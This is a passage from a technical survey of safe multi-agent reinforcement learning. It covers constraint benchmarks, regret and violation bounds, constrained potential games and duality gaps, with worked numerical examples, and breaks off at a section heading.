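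The journal version added a third benchmark, Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym. In its ShadowHandOver task, one simulated hand must pass an object to another, and a safety constraint limits how far one finger of the first hand may move. Gu and colleagues show MAPPO-Lagrangian performing this task safely on the accompanying web page, with the hands divided among agents in a 2x6 arrangement. They conclude that their methods balanced reward and safety best among the methods tested.

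### Reading the curves

An average over five seeds can hide a serious accident. If each point on a curve comes from 32 evaluation episodes per seed, as the settings suggest, it represents 160 episodes. An average cost of 0.2, exactly the Ant's limit, could mean that 32 episodes had one unsafe step each, or that the robot spent 32 steps against a wall in one episode and had no unsafe steps in the other 159. The paper doesn't report violation rates, which would distinguish between these cases.

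Gu and colleagues label a video of MAPPO-Lagrangian in the bent corridor as unsafe in their code documentation, but they label one as safe on the web page for the journal version. The videos may come from different training runs. Either way, a single video is not enough to show whether the method is safe on this task.

A robot divided into parts is also an unusual team, because its agents can't collide with one another or travel separately, and the cost depends on the position of a torso that all of them move. The published cost formulas have no separate term for each agent, so all agents appear to receive the same cost when the robot gets too close to the wall. If so, an agent that reduces its own cost also reduces its teammates' costs.

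Sharing a cost removes the situation in which MACPO's cost bound fails most clearly. If the van in the earlier example had shared the car's cost, the van's cost advantage would have reflected the harm. Good results on a divided robot are therefore weak evidence that a method will work for teams of separate vehicles or warehouse robots with private costs.

The limits were probably not very demanding either. In the Ant's 10-metre corridor, the robot can use a strip 6.4 metres wide without any cost, and walking down the middle both earns reward and avoids the walls. HAPPO's violations show that agents don't find this solution without some penalty, but a small fixed penalty might have been enough. Gu and colleagues tested neither a fixed penalty nor any other constrained method, such as Safe Dec-PG or CMIX. They also didn't try a single constrained agent controlling the whole robot, which would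 have shown whether dividing the robot among several agents made safety harder to learn. They used only one limit for most tasks, so the results can't show how reward changes as the limit becomes tighter.

Gu and colleagues designed the methods, the tasks and the limits. This was reasonable when no benchmark existed, but it meant that people who wanted the methods to succeed made many of the choices. The results are from 2021, and later comparisons used other tasks and often other versions of the code. Shmueli and Shperberg, for example, took both methods from the SafePO library. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they planned to test their algorithms on physical robots. Gu, Huang and colleagues later turned to real robots in *Safe Multiagent Learning With Soft Constrained Policy Optimization in Real Robot Control*, and noted that research on real-world uses of safe multi-agent learning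 still needed improvement.

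## Regret and violation bounds in a two-player constrained game

MACPO was designed to keep every policy within its cost limits throughout training. A weaker guarantee, which is easier to achieve, allows the agents to exceed the cost limit while they learn but requires the total excess to grow more slowly than the number of episodes. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) proved a bound of this kind in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and believed it was the first for a constrained Markov game. Their game has two opponents who move independently, which is a very different setting from a team of robots.

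### Two opponents with one budget

The min-player tries to minimize the reward, and the max-player tries to maximize it. Each has its own states and actions, and neither player's actions affect the other's next state. Neither player knows its transition probabilities at the start. An episode lasts L steps, and the reward at each step depends on both players' states and actions.

Each player also has a cost between 0 and 1 per step, which depends only on its own state and action. (Ding and colleagues call these costs utilities.) If G and H are the two players' expected total costs in an episode, the constraint is

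G + H ≤ d

An example is two rival delivery firms in a town that caps their combined driving distance in the centre. One firm's driving doesn't affect how the other's vans move, but every kilometre it drives there leaves less distance for its rival.

The rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, while the costs vary randomly around fixed averages. This restriction on costs is necessary. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) restates a 2009 result that no algorithm can make both regret and violation grow more slowly than the number of episodes if an adversary picks both the losses and the costs.

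The players should end up at a constrained Nash equilibrium, where a player that changes only its own policy either gains nothing or breaks the constraint.

### Counting visits instead of choosing probabilities

The occupancy measure q(x, a, x′) is the probability that a player visits state x during an episode, takes action a and moves to x′. Using it turns expected cost from a complicated function of the policy's probabilities into a simple sum of costs weighted by q.

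Suppose a robot enters an aisle with probability u and, once inside, drives fast with probability v. Driving fast in the aisle has a cost of 1, so the expected cost is uv. One policy always enters and drives slowly (u = 1, v = 0). Another never enters, but would drive fast if it did (u = 0, v = 1). Both have an expected cost of 0. But the policy halfway between them (u = v = 0.5) has an expected cost of 0.25, which would exceed a limit of 0.1 that the other two meet.

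Averaging the visits avoids this. The first policy visits "aisle, slow" with probability 1 and the second never visits the aisle, so the average visit probability is 0.5 for "aisle, slow" and 0 for "aisle, fast". The cost is still zero. Dividing the average visits to each action by the average visits to its state gives a policy that enters the aisle half of the time and always drives slowly there.

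A list of numbers is a valid occupancy measure if the visits at each step add up to 1 and the flow into every state equals the flow out. These conditions are linear, so the valid measures form a convex set. The two players' transitions are independent, so the probability that they are in a given pair of situations is the product of their occupancies, q_1 and q_2. The game becomes

minimise over q_1, maximise over q_2: Σ_t R_t(q_1, q_2), subject to G(q_1) + H(q_2) ≤ d

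R_t, the expected reward in episode t, is linear in q_1 when q_2 is fixed, and in q_2 when q_1 is fixed. The constraint is linear in both. This is a fairly well-behaved constrained saddle-point problem.

### How UCB-CSAPO learns

Ding and colleagues call their algorithm upper confidence bound constrained saddle-point optimisation, or UCB-CSAPO. It updates both players' occupancy measures and one shared multiplier before each episode.

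The players don't know their transitions, so the algorithm estimates them from counts of past visits. It puts a margin of error around each estimate and accepts any occupancy measure that is consistent with some transition probabilities within those margins. With high probability, the accepted set contains every occupancy measure that is possible under the true transition probabilities. Searching the whole set is optimistic because a player can plan as if poorly known transitions were favourable.

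The margins start out very wide. For a state-action pair with N visits, the margin is the square root of

2 × (number of possible next states) × log(T|A||X|/δ) / N

where T is the number of episodes, |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted chance of error. With 20 possible next states, 10,000 episodes, 200 states, 5 actions and δ = 0.01, this is about √(829/N). Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 on this scale, so the estimate rules out nothing until the player has tried the action about 207 times. Until then, the algorithm can plan as if the action never led anywhere costly.

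The next step is mirror descent, a form of gradient descent suited to probabilities. The min-player picks the q_1 in its set that minimises

V R(q_1, q_2) + λ G(q_1) + D(q_1 | previous q_1) / η

using the reward and cost functions of the last episode and the opponent's last occupancy measure. D is a version of the KL divergence, so the last term keeps the new measure close to the old one. In effect, the update multiplies the occupancy of each action by a factor that shrinks with its reward and priced cost, then moves the result back into the permitted set. The max-player maximises V R(q_1, q_2) − λ H(q_2) − D/η in the same way. Before each update, the algorithm mixes in a little uniform behaviour, so that no action disappears entirely.

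Either player can cause an excess, so the designer has to decide who pays for it. Ding and colleagues charge both. The multiplier step adds up the joint excess:

λ ← max(0, λ + G(q_1) + H(q_2) − d)

The settings V = L√T and η = 1/(TL) explain the bound. The players respond to the weight of cost relative to reward, λ/V. If L = 10 and T = 10,000 episodes, then V = 1,000. Suppose the min-player, which tries to keep reward low, can choose a safe action with a reward of 0.8 or an action with a reward of 0.2 and a cost of 1. It prefers the costly action until λ/V exceeds 0.6, which happens when λ passes 600. Since λ starts at zero, it can reach 600 only after a total excess cost of at least 600. With a million episodes, V is 10,000 and the total excess has to reach 6,000, so a run 100 times as long needs ten times as much violation before the min-player switches to the safe action.

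### What a √T bound permits

With high probability, regret and violation over T episodes are both at most of order

(|X| + |Y|) L √( T(|A| + |B|) )

leaving out logarithms, where |Y| and |B| are the max-player's numbers of states and actions. Twice as many states double the bound, and so do four times as many actions. The growth with T is the best possible apart from logarithms. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on the number of states is not.

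Suppose that for some game the violation bound works out as 10√T.

| Episodes | Total violation permitted | Average per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

The average violation falls towards zero while the total keeps rising. On a real robot, where a unit of cost might be a collision, the total in the second column reflects the damage done, and the bound allows most of that damage to occur in the first few hundred episodes.

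In practice, the constants are much larger than 10. With 200 states, 5 actions for each player and L = 10, the expression above is about 12,650√T. The two players can't exceed any limit by more than 20 in one episode, or 20T over T episodes, and the bound is smaller than 20T only after about 400,000 episodes.

The expression also leaves out the safety margin ξ, the amount by which some joint policy must stay below the limit (Slater's condition again). One term in the proof's bound on the multiplier is

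√T × (64L²/ξ) × log(128L²/ξ)

With L = 10 and ξ = 1, this is about 60,500√T, which drops below 20T after roughly 9 million episodes. With ξ = 0.1, it takes about 1.4 billion. Constants in such proofs are usually very loose, so the algorithm may do far better, but the body of the paper contains no experiments to test this.

### Safe episodes can pay for unsafe ones

Ding and colleagues define violation as

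Violation(T) = max( 0, Σ_t (G_t + H_t − d) )

where G_t and H_t are the expected costs of the policies used in episode t. The maximum comes after the sum, so an episode below the limit cancels one above it. If the cost is 10 above the limit in every odd episode and 10 below it in every even one, the violation after 10,000 episodes is zero.

The stricter measure takes the maximum inside the sum, Σ_t max(0, G_t + H_t − d), and gives 50,000 for the same run. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) compares, for a single agent, measures that let negative terms cancel positive ones with measures that don't. It notes that a bound on the stricter kind implies a bound on the other, but not the reverse. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Müller, Ramponi and colleagues write that they do not consider such cancellation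 safe in practice. Their single-agent algorithm achieves a bound of order √T without cancellation.

The difference shows up in practice. In the experiments of *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), again with one agent, an ordinary primal-dual method kept oscillating across the cost limit throughout. Its average errors still shrank, but the strict measures grew linearly with the number of episodes. Adding a regularisation term damped the oscillations. UCB-CSAPO uses the same kind of multiplier step, and its √T bound doesn't rule out such oscillations.

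Regret has a similar gap. It is

Regret(T) = Σ_t ( R_t(q_1^t, q_2*) − R_t(q_1*, q_2^t) )

where q_1* and q_2* are the equilibrium measures and q_1^t and q_2^t are the ones used in episode t. Each player's policy is tested against an equilibrium opponent instead of the one it actually faced. A player that breaks the limit can do better than the equilibrium, which makes its part of the regret negative. A low regret therefore means little unless the violation is low too.

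### Testing the assumptions on a team of robots

The proof relies on one player minimising R_t while the other maximises it. In a cooperative team, both players maximise the same product of occupancies, so the problem is no longer convex, and two robots can settle on a mediocre division of work that neither can improve alone.

The independent transitions in Ding and colleagues' game are a worse fit, because they don't let one robot block another's path. Robots that carry a load together, block a corridor or control different legs of one body need the shared transitions of Gu and colleagues' game, which *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also uses.

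The constraint also cannot represent collisions, because it adds two separate costs. That suits a budget for energy or mileage, but a collision depends on both robots at once, like the crash between the warehouse robots that tried to swap places. A designer could substitute a more cautious constraint that is still a sum. For example, if two cars enter a junction with probabilities p_1 and p_2, keeping p_1 + p_2 below about 0.63 ensures that the collision probability p_1 p_2 is at most 0.1. But this rules out the obvious solution, in which one car always goes and the other always waits. If the team earns 1 when exactly one car enters, the substitute lowers the best expected reward from 1 to about 0.63.

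The algorithm also needs the complete reward and cost functions after every episode, including values for situations that never occurred, and each player's update uses the other's occupancy measure. A simulator can supply all this, but robots learning in a real warehouse observe only the results of their own actions.

The theory does not cover neural networks. UCB-CSAPO stores a number for every combination of state, action and next state, and it counts the same position at ten different steps of the episode as ten states. A robot with eight joints has 10^16 combinations of joint angles and speeds, even if the program distinguishes only ten angles and ten speeds for each joint. A designer could train networks with the same multiplier rule, but the updates would no longer be steps in a convex set, so the proof would not apply.

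The remaining assumptions are easier to meet. Many robot tasks have a safe policy with some margin, such as standing still, and costs in robotics seldom change from one episode to the next.

### Teams that share their transitions

Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, studied games closer to cooperative robotics. All agents act in one shared environment, and costs can depend on their joint action, so a constraint can limit collisions. The game must have a potential, a single function Φ of the joint policy that changes by exactly as much as an agent's own return when that agent alone changes its policy. In a team with one shared reward, Φ is the team's return.

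Their algorithm, CA-CMPG, updates one agent's policy per round. With the other policies fixed, each agent solves a single-agent CMDP to find its best feasible policy, and only the agent with the largest gain adopts its new policy. Training stops when no agent can gain more than ε/2. Each adopted change raises Φ by more than ε/2, and Φ can rise by at most nH in total for n agents and H steps, so there are at most 2nH/ε rounds. With four agents, 50 steps and ε = 1, the bound is 400 rounds.

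If the agents know the transitions and start with a feasible joint policy, every joint policy they adopt is feasible, and the last one is within ε of a constrained Nash equilibrium. This is much stronger than a √T bound, because no episode's violation has to be offset by other episodes. The constraint still limits only expected cost. In a test on a 4 × 4 grid with a limit of 0.1, two agents began with no collisions and finished with a collision in about one episode in ten, as the limit allowed.

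An equilibrium can be far from the best feasible policy. Suppose the team earns 1 when car 1 enters the junction and 0.6 when car 2 does, and the probability of a collision, which occurs when both enter, must not exceed 0.1. If car 2 always enters, car 1 can enter with a probability of at most 0.1, for a total of 0.7. Neither car can improve the total alone without breaking the limit. The team would earn 1.06 if car 1 always entered and car 2 entered with a probability of 0.1, but car 2 would have to give way first.

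When the transitions are unknown, the guarantee depends on how the agents collect data. With a simulator that they can set to any state and action, they need on the order of H⁸/(ε³ζ²) samples, where H is the episode length and the numbers of agents, states and actions are left out. They may simulate unsafe actions freely. If they have to explore safely by acting in the environment, they need on the order of H¹⁰/(ε⁵c²) samples, so doubling the episode length takes about a thousand times as many.

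ζ and c are safety margins, and they hide a strong condition. Whatever the others do, each agent must be able to bring the team's cost below the limit by changing its own policy. Two cars at a junction satisfy this, because either can wait. Three cars don't: if two of them always collide, the third can't prevent it. The version with safe exploration asks for a margin c only when the others' policies are compatible with the limit, but c can't exceed ζ, and two cars that already use up the whole collision limit leave the third no margin at all.

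### Learning without taking turns

Agents that take turns updating need a coordinator. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024) removed that need in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*. Their agents update simultaneously, and each observes only the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and a cost shared by all agents.

In each outer round of iProxCMPG, the agents look for a better joint policy near the current one. A quadratic penalty on distance from the current policy makes this smaller problem convex. The agents solve it without a multiplier, by each checking the estimated team cost. If the cost is no more than a set tolerance above the limit, the agent follows the gradient of its own reward. Otherwise, it takes a step to reduce cost. The tolerance shrinks during each round.

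Jordan and colleagues prove that the joint policy at the end of at least one round is an ε-approximate constrained equilibrium. This takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps with exact gradients. With sampled episodes it takes about 1/ε⁷ samples, so halving ε requires about 128 times as many, and the guarantee holds only in expectation. The theorem doesn't show which round produces such a policy, and the last round's policy may not be one.

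It also gives no bound on violations during training. The agents must start from a strictly safe policy, but within each round they use intermediate policies and turn back only after the estimated cost is too high. The agents also still need some coordination, since they must all run the same algorithm and make the same random choice of which intermediate policy to keep.

The two tests were small. In the first, groups of two, four or eight factories chose between clean and dirty production, with a limit on clean choices that represented a minimum level of output. In the second, producers sold electricity under a cap on total supply. The constraint held approximately in the first test and on average in the second. Jordan and colleagues leave neural networks and separate costs for each agent to future work.

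### Results from 2025 and 2026

Progress since then has been faster for single agents than for teams. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) improves the 1/ε⁴ rate to 1/ε³, but only for potential games with continuous actions and no changing state. It adds the logarithm of the remaining safety margin to the potential. This term falls without bound as the margin approaches zero, so the algorithm takes smaller steps near the constraint limit. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) again assumes that each player's state evolves separately, which is the assumption that fits robot teams worst.

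An exact potential is also hard to find once robots have individual rewards. In *Markov α-Potential Games*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) showed that every finite Markov game has an approximate potential with some error α, and that maximising it gives an equilibrium to within α. Their result doesn't cover constraints, and it is useful only if α is small.

Several recent single-agent methods do not rely on later episodes to compensate for violations. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same kinds of reward and cost as Ding and colleagues, but mixes a baseline policy into the learner's behaviour to protect the constraint. This can increase regret by as much as 3 in a ten-step episode when the baseline has a weight of 0.3. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) handles strict feasibility by training against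 a slightly tighter limit than the real one, which leaves room for estimation errors.

These techniques don't all carry over to teams. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) proves a violation bound of order √T by bounding how much reward an agent can gain from exceeding its cost limit. If the best multiplier is λ*, a total excess of z can bring at most about λ*z in extra reward, so the extra reward can't mask a large violation in the analysis. That step requires strong duality, which means the multiplier form of the problem has the same best value as the original. Strong duality holds for a single agent, but Alatur and colleagues found a two-agent team for which it fails.

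## Why multiplier methods can miss the best safe policy

A multiplier method trains the agents to maximize reward minus λ times cost. It can find the best safe policy only if that policy maximizes this quantity for some value of λ. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) proved in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such a λ may not exist when the agents choose their actions independently.

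### Strong duality and the step that fails

In the game behind the Lagrangian L(π, λ), the team picks π to make L large and an opponent picks λ ≥ 0 to make it small. If the team has to move first, it gets

P = max_π min_λ L(π, λ)

This is the return of the best safe policy. If the opponent moves first, the team gets

D = min_λ max_π L(π, λ)

Multiplier methods search for D, since they fix the multiplier λ and then optimize the team's policy for that λ. D is never below P, because the team does at least as well when its policy is chosen after λ. The difference Δ = D − P is the duality gap, and strong duality means the gap is zero.

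The single-agent problem has strong duality because expected reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measures from the previous section, and the valid occupancy measures form a convex set. Under these conditions, a minimax theorem guarantees the same optimal value whether the policy or the multiplier is chosen first. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives a proof along these lines, using Slater's condition. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) extends the result to neural network policies, with an error that depends on how well the network can approximate an arbitrary policy.

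Even a single-agent problem can have a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) found one when the agent has to prepare for a range of possible transition probabilities. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single known model.

A team faces an extra condition even when the model is known. Let ν(s, a) be the discounted share of time that the team spends in state s taking joint action a. Chen and colleagues' first theorem states that ν belongs to a product policy only if, for every agent m,

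ν(s, a) × ν(s) = ν(s, a^m) × ν(s, a^−m)

Here ν(s) counts all visits to s, ν(s, a^m) counts those where agent m takes its part of the joint action, and ν(s, a^−m) counts those where the others take theirs. The condition multiplies unknowns together, so it is quadratic. For two agents with two actions each, it reduces to

ν(0,0) × ν(1,1) = ν(0,1) × ν(1,0)

A team that always plays (0,0) satisfies this condition because both sides are zero, and so does a team that always plays (1,1). The average of their occupancy measures puts 1/2 on each of the two joint actions, so the left side is 1/4 and the right side is zero. The set of permitted occupancy measures is therefore not convex, and the minimax theorem no longer applies.

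The quadratic condition also makes the problem computationally harder. Chen and colleagues point out that linear programming solves the problem for a single constrained agent, and ordinary value iteration solves it for an unconstrained team. A constrained team has to meet both linear and quadratic conditions, and they know of no polynomial-time algorithm for that combination.

### A team that is either idle or unsafe

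In an invented example, two agents each choose 0 (stay idle) or 1 (act), once and without communicating. The team receives a reward of 1 if both act. It incurs a cost of 1 if at least one acts, and its expected cost must not exceed 1/2.

If the agents act independently with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is pq and the expected cost is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). With u = 1 − p and v = 1 − q, the cost limit requires uv ≥ 1/2. When uv is exactly 1/2, the reward equals 3/2 − (u + v), which is largest when u = v = √½, or about 0.707. So in the best independent policy, each agent acts with probability of about 0.293, and the expected reward is 0.293², or about 0.086.

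The Lagrangian is

L = pq − λ( 1/2 − (1 − p)(1 − q) )

For fixed q and λ, this is linear in p, so p = 0 or p = 1 is always among the best choices. The same holds for q, so we only need to compare the four pairs where p and q are each 0 or 1. The table also includes the best safe policy.

| λ | Both idle | Both act | Only one acts | Each acts with probability 0.293 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.086 |
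| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.086 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.086 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.086 |

The team's best value at multiplier λ is the larger of λ/2 and 1 − λ/2. This is smallest at λ = 1, so D = 0.5. P is 0.086, so the gap is 0.414. At λ = 1, the team can reach 0.5 by staying idle, which gives no reward, or by having both agents act, which incurs twice the allowed cost.

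The best safe policy has a cost of exactly 1/2, which is the limit, so its penalty term is zero and it scores 0.086 for every λ. For any λ, at least one of the two extremes scores 0.5 or more, so no λ makes the best safe policy a maximiser.

An algorithm that takes small gradient steps could in principle still stop there, because at λ = 0.414 both derivatives of L are zero at p = q = 0.293. But if the two agents raise or lower their probabilities together by a small amount x, L increases by about 1.41x². In the spring equation that Stooke and colleagues used, this amounts to negative friction, so a small disturbance grows.

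Suppose instead that the agents find the best response to each value of λ, which starts at 0 and is updated with a step size of 0.6. Both agents act for the first four updates, raising λ by 0.3 each time until it reaches 1.2. Then both stay idle and λ falls to 0.9, so they act again and it returns to 1.2, and the two policies keep alternating. The average cost is 1/2, which meets the limit, and the average reward is also 1/2. But the designer deploys a single policy, and acting exceeds the cost limit while idling earns no reward. A different step size changes only how long the agents act at first and how far λ swings. Once λ has passed 1, the policies still alternate at every update, so the multiplier's lag isn't the cause.

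A single agent controlling both choices would alternate in the same way, but averaging the occupancy measures of its two policies would give a single policy that acts in half of its episodes. Two independent agents can't do this. If each acts half of the time, the team earns 0.25 at a cost of 0.75.

### What a shared coin is worth

Two agents that see the same coin toss can solve the problem by both acting on heads and both staying idle on tails. This gives an expected reward of 0.5 and an expected cost of 0.5. No policy within the limit can do better, because the team incurs the cost every time it earns the reward.

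With the coin, the team earns exactly D, and Chen and colleagues' proof shows why. When the multiplier is fixed, the team has an ordinary unconstrained problem, which always has a deterministic best policy. Agents that never randomise lose nothing by choosing independently, so D is the same whether or not they can coordinate. A team that can coordinate fully is mathematically a single agent, so strong duality holds and its best safe policy earns D. The gap is therefore the extra reward that the best coordinated safe policy earns over the best independent safe policy.

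A shared coin is easy to provide because the designer can give all the agents the same seed for a random number generator before deployment. The agents then don't need to exchange messages while they act, but they must stay in step. If one robot restarts and loses its place in the sequence, it may act while the other stays idle, which incurs the cost without earning the reward. The coin also satisfies the limit only on average, since half of the episodes still have a cost of 1.

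Letting agents base their choices on a clock can sometimes have the same effect. In Chen and colleagues' first example, two agents repeatedly choose 0 or 1 in a single state, with γ = 1/2, and earn 1 at each step where their choices match. One safety score is the discounted count of steps where both choose 0, the other is the discounted count where both choose 1, and each must be at least 1/8. If the agents choose independently with fixed probabilities, the best they can earn is 1.25, which they get when both choose 0 with probability 1/4 or both choose it with probability 3/4. D is 2, so the gap is 3/4.

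However, this result assumes that policies depend only on the state. The fourth step has a discounted weight of exactly 1/8. If agents could count steps, both would choose 1 at that step and 0 at every other step. This would satisfy both floors and earn the full 2.

Alatur and colleagues had already found a gap with a different two-agent game. The team earns 3 if both agents choose their first action, 4 if both choose their second and 2 if they differ. Only the pair of second actions has a cost, of 1, and the limit is again 1/2. The best independent policy earns about 3.09 and D is 3.5, so the gap is 0.41, the same as in the invented example. Here too, only one of the two maximisers at the best multiplier is safe. But it earns 3, only 0.09 less than the best independent policy, whereas the safe maximiser in the invented example earns nothing, so a designer can't tell from the size of the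 gap alone how much reward the safe maximiser gives up.

Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, claim the opposite for teams in which each agent sees only part of the state. They repeat the claim in a longer paper, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023). Both papers explicitly rule out common randomness. The invented example meets their assumptions and contradicts their theorem.

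Their proof relies on two different kinds of average. Averaging "both idle" and "both act" separately for each agent gives another independent policy, but at λ = 1 it scores 0, while the two original policies score 0.5 each. Averaging the joint behaviour instead keeps the score at 0.5, but gives the shared coin, which their model excludes. The minimax theorem needs a single kind of average that keeps the policy independent and also preserves the score.

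Kahe and Kebriaei note that the gap persists when networks represent the policies. *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL* (2025), which uses a variant of MAPPO-Lagrangian, argues that its own gap is approximately zero. Its analysis assumes one agent following one high-level policy, in which case the gap shrinks with the network's approximation error. That reasoning doesn't apply to several agents that choose independently, because better networks would not let them coordinate their random choices.

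### What Chen and colleagues prove about primal-dual training

Chen and colleagues analyse an idealised algorithm. In each of T iterations, it solves the team's problem at the current multipliers almost exactly, estimates the safety scores, and raises the multiplier of any score that is below its floor. Each multiplier stays between zero and a cap,

λ_max = ( 2/(1 − γ) + 2Δ ) / δ

where δ is the margin by which some policy clears the floor. At the end, the algorithm returns the policy from a randomly drawn iteration.

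According to their second theorem, the expected reward falls short of that of the best independent safe policy by at most order 1/√T. The sum of the expected violations, each multiplied by its cap, is at most 2Δ plus a term of order 1/√T. The gap Δ is absent from the reward bound because a mixture of safe and unsafe policies can earn more than the best independent safe one. Its presence in the violation bound means that longer training may never remove the violations. Earlier analyses, such as Lu and colleagues', showed only that training approaches a stationary point.

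The violation bound is wrong as stated, because it fails in the paper's first example. There the algorithm always returns "both 0" or "both 1", each of which misses a floor by the full 1/8. If both agents choose at random with equal probability, each score is 1/2, so δ can be 3/8. The cap is then (4 + 1.5)/(3/8), or about 14.7, and the weighted violation is 14.7/8, or about 1.83, in every iteration. The bound approaches 2Δ = 1.5, so the violation eventually exceeds it.

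The proof wrongly picks a new comparison multiplier for each iteration, depending on which floors that iteration's policy misses. The inequality it uses holds only if the comparison multiplier is the same for all iterations. With a fixed multiplier, the argument limits only the average shortfall, so safe iterations can cancel unsafe ones, as in Ding and colleagues' measure of violation. The examples still show that strong duality fails, because they don't depend on this proof.

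### An algorithm without multipliers

Chen and colleagues also propose an algorithm that works on the constrained problem directly. In each iteration it checks the safety scores in random order. If it finds one that is below its floor by more than a tolerance, all the agents take a step to raise that score, and otherwise they take a step to raise the reward. Agent m updates its policy by

new π^m(a^m|s) ∝ π^m(a^m|s) × exp( α Q^m(s, a^m) )

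where α is the step size and Q^m is the expected total of the chosen score or reward if agent m begins with action a^m and the others follow their current policies.

The analysis has an error term called the advantage gap, ζ, but no duality gap. The advantage gap is the largest difference, over all states, actions and policies, between the team's advantage for a joint action and the sum of the agents' individual advantages. It is zero exactly when the team's value is a sum of individual values, as in VDN. Suppose both agents in the invented example are always idle. Neither would gain any reward by acting alone, so their individual advantages are zero, but acting together has an advantage of 1. The advantage gap for reward is therefore 1, as large as the whole reward.

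With M agents, the bounds on lost reward and on violation are of order

√( M / (T(1 − γ)⁵) ) + ζ/(1 − γ)²

where the reward bound uses the advantage gap for reward, and the violation bound uses the largest one among the safety scores. At γ = 0.9 the second term is 100ζ, while a team that earns at most 1 per step can't have a return above 10. So the reward bound gives no information unless ζ is below about 0.1, even with constant factors left out. Collisions depend on two agents at once, so a collision score is unlikely to have such a small gap.

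Chen and colleagues show that either algorithm can outperform the other. In their first example, the primal-dual algorithm never produces a safe policy, while the direct algorithm reaches safe policies close to the best one. They tested the direct algorithm from five starting points with α = 0.001, and its policies were safe after about 2,500 iterations.

This success depends on where training starts. The theorem covers only starting policies in which each agent chooses 0 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.45, and the best probability is 0.25. If both agents start at exactly 1/2, both floors are satisfied and the update changes nothing, so the team stays at a reward of 1 instead of reaching 1.25. The algorithm also needed a negative tolerance, which sets its targets slightly above the floors.

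The second example reverses the result. The team earns 1 per step if both agents choose 0. Its one safety score is higher when their choices match, and must be at least 1.8 out of 2. Always choosing 0 is the safest and most rewarding policy, and the primal-dual algorithm finds it in the first iteration. The direct algorithm fails from any start where the two agents' probabilities of choosing 0 add up to 1. If they are 0.7 and 0.3, for example, each agent moves towards the action the other chooses more often. Both probabilities reach 1/2, where the agents' choices match half of the time and neither agent can improve the score alone.

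A random start would almost never lie exactly on that line, so this failure is less damaging than it looks. If both agents instead start at 0.4, the updates push them towards choosing 1, and the probability of choosing 0 settles near 0.053, where the safety score is at its floor. The team is then roughly safe but earns only about 0.006 out of a possible 2.

### Unsteady scores in a grid world

The last experiment is closer to a robot task. Two agents start in the same cell of a 4 × 4 grid and walk to a target two cells away, with a reward of −1 for each step and γ = 0.9. They lose one safety point whenever they share a cell other than the target, so they always lose one at the start. The direct route takes two steps and the shortest detour takes four. A safety floor of −1 permits no further collisions, so one agent has to take the detour, and the two agents' average return is −2.67.

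Chen and colleagues compared their two algorithms with CNAC, an older primal-dual method that takes gradient steps. All three methods used exact values, so there was no sampling noise. All three reached the safe region within ten iterations. Their primal-dual algorithm found the best policy within three iterations and their direct algorithm within 70, while CNAC settled at a return of about −4.5.

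When Chen and colleagues lowered the floor to −1.1, which permits an occasional collision, the safety scores of all three methods became less steady and sometimes fell below it. They attribute this to a nonzero duality gap, but that explanation is doubtful for the direct algorithm, which has no multiplier. They also changed some step sizes between the two tests, from 1 to 0.4 for the direct algorithm and from 0.2 to 0.8 for CNAC's policy steps.

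The gap in this task is also zero at the lower floor. One agent can always take the direct route while the other takes it with probability 1/9 and the detour otherwise. A collision after one step has a weight of 0.9, so the safety score is −1 − 0.9/9 = −1.1, which equals the floor, and the average return is −2.584. At λ = 0.855, the plan with one detour and the plan with none both have a Lagrangian of −2.584, and no other plan has a higher one, so D and P are equal. The team loses nothing by choosing independently because only one agent has to randomise.

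A likelier cause for the primal-dual algorithm is that it picks a deterministic plan in every iteration, while the best policy at this floor needs a random choice. The algorithm can then jump between the two plans, as it would with a single agent.

The theorem also doesn't establish how large the gap is in practical tasks. Chen and colleagues calculate it only for their one-state example, and their general upper bound, 1/(1 − γ), is as large as the highest possible return. The gap is zero whenever the best coordinated safe policy needs no randomness, or needs it from only one agent. It may also be small when agents observe the same detailed state. For example, the positions of a walking robot's joints depend on its agents' earlier random actions, so the agents can use them as a shared source of randomness from the second step onwards.

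A researcher could estimate the gap by training the same team with and without a shared random number in the agents' observations. If the team got clearly more reward with the shared number under the same cost limit, choosing actions independently would be limiting its reward in that task. Imperfect training could hide a small difference.

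## MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian retested on StarCraft battles and speed limits

A team can fail for simpler reasons than a duality gap, such as a multiplier that rises too slowly or too far, or agents that have a low cost only because they haven't learned the task. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian quickly learned to satisfy their constraints, even from unsafe starting policies. Later tests on robots with speed limits and on StarCraft II battles gave more mixed results, especially for MACPO.

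### Speed limits for divided robots

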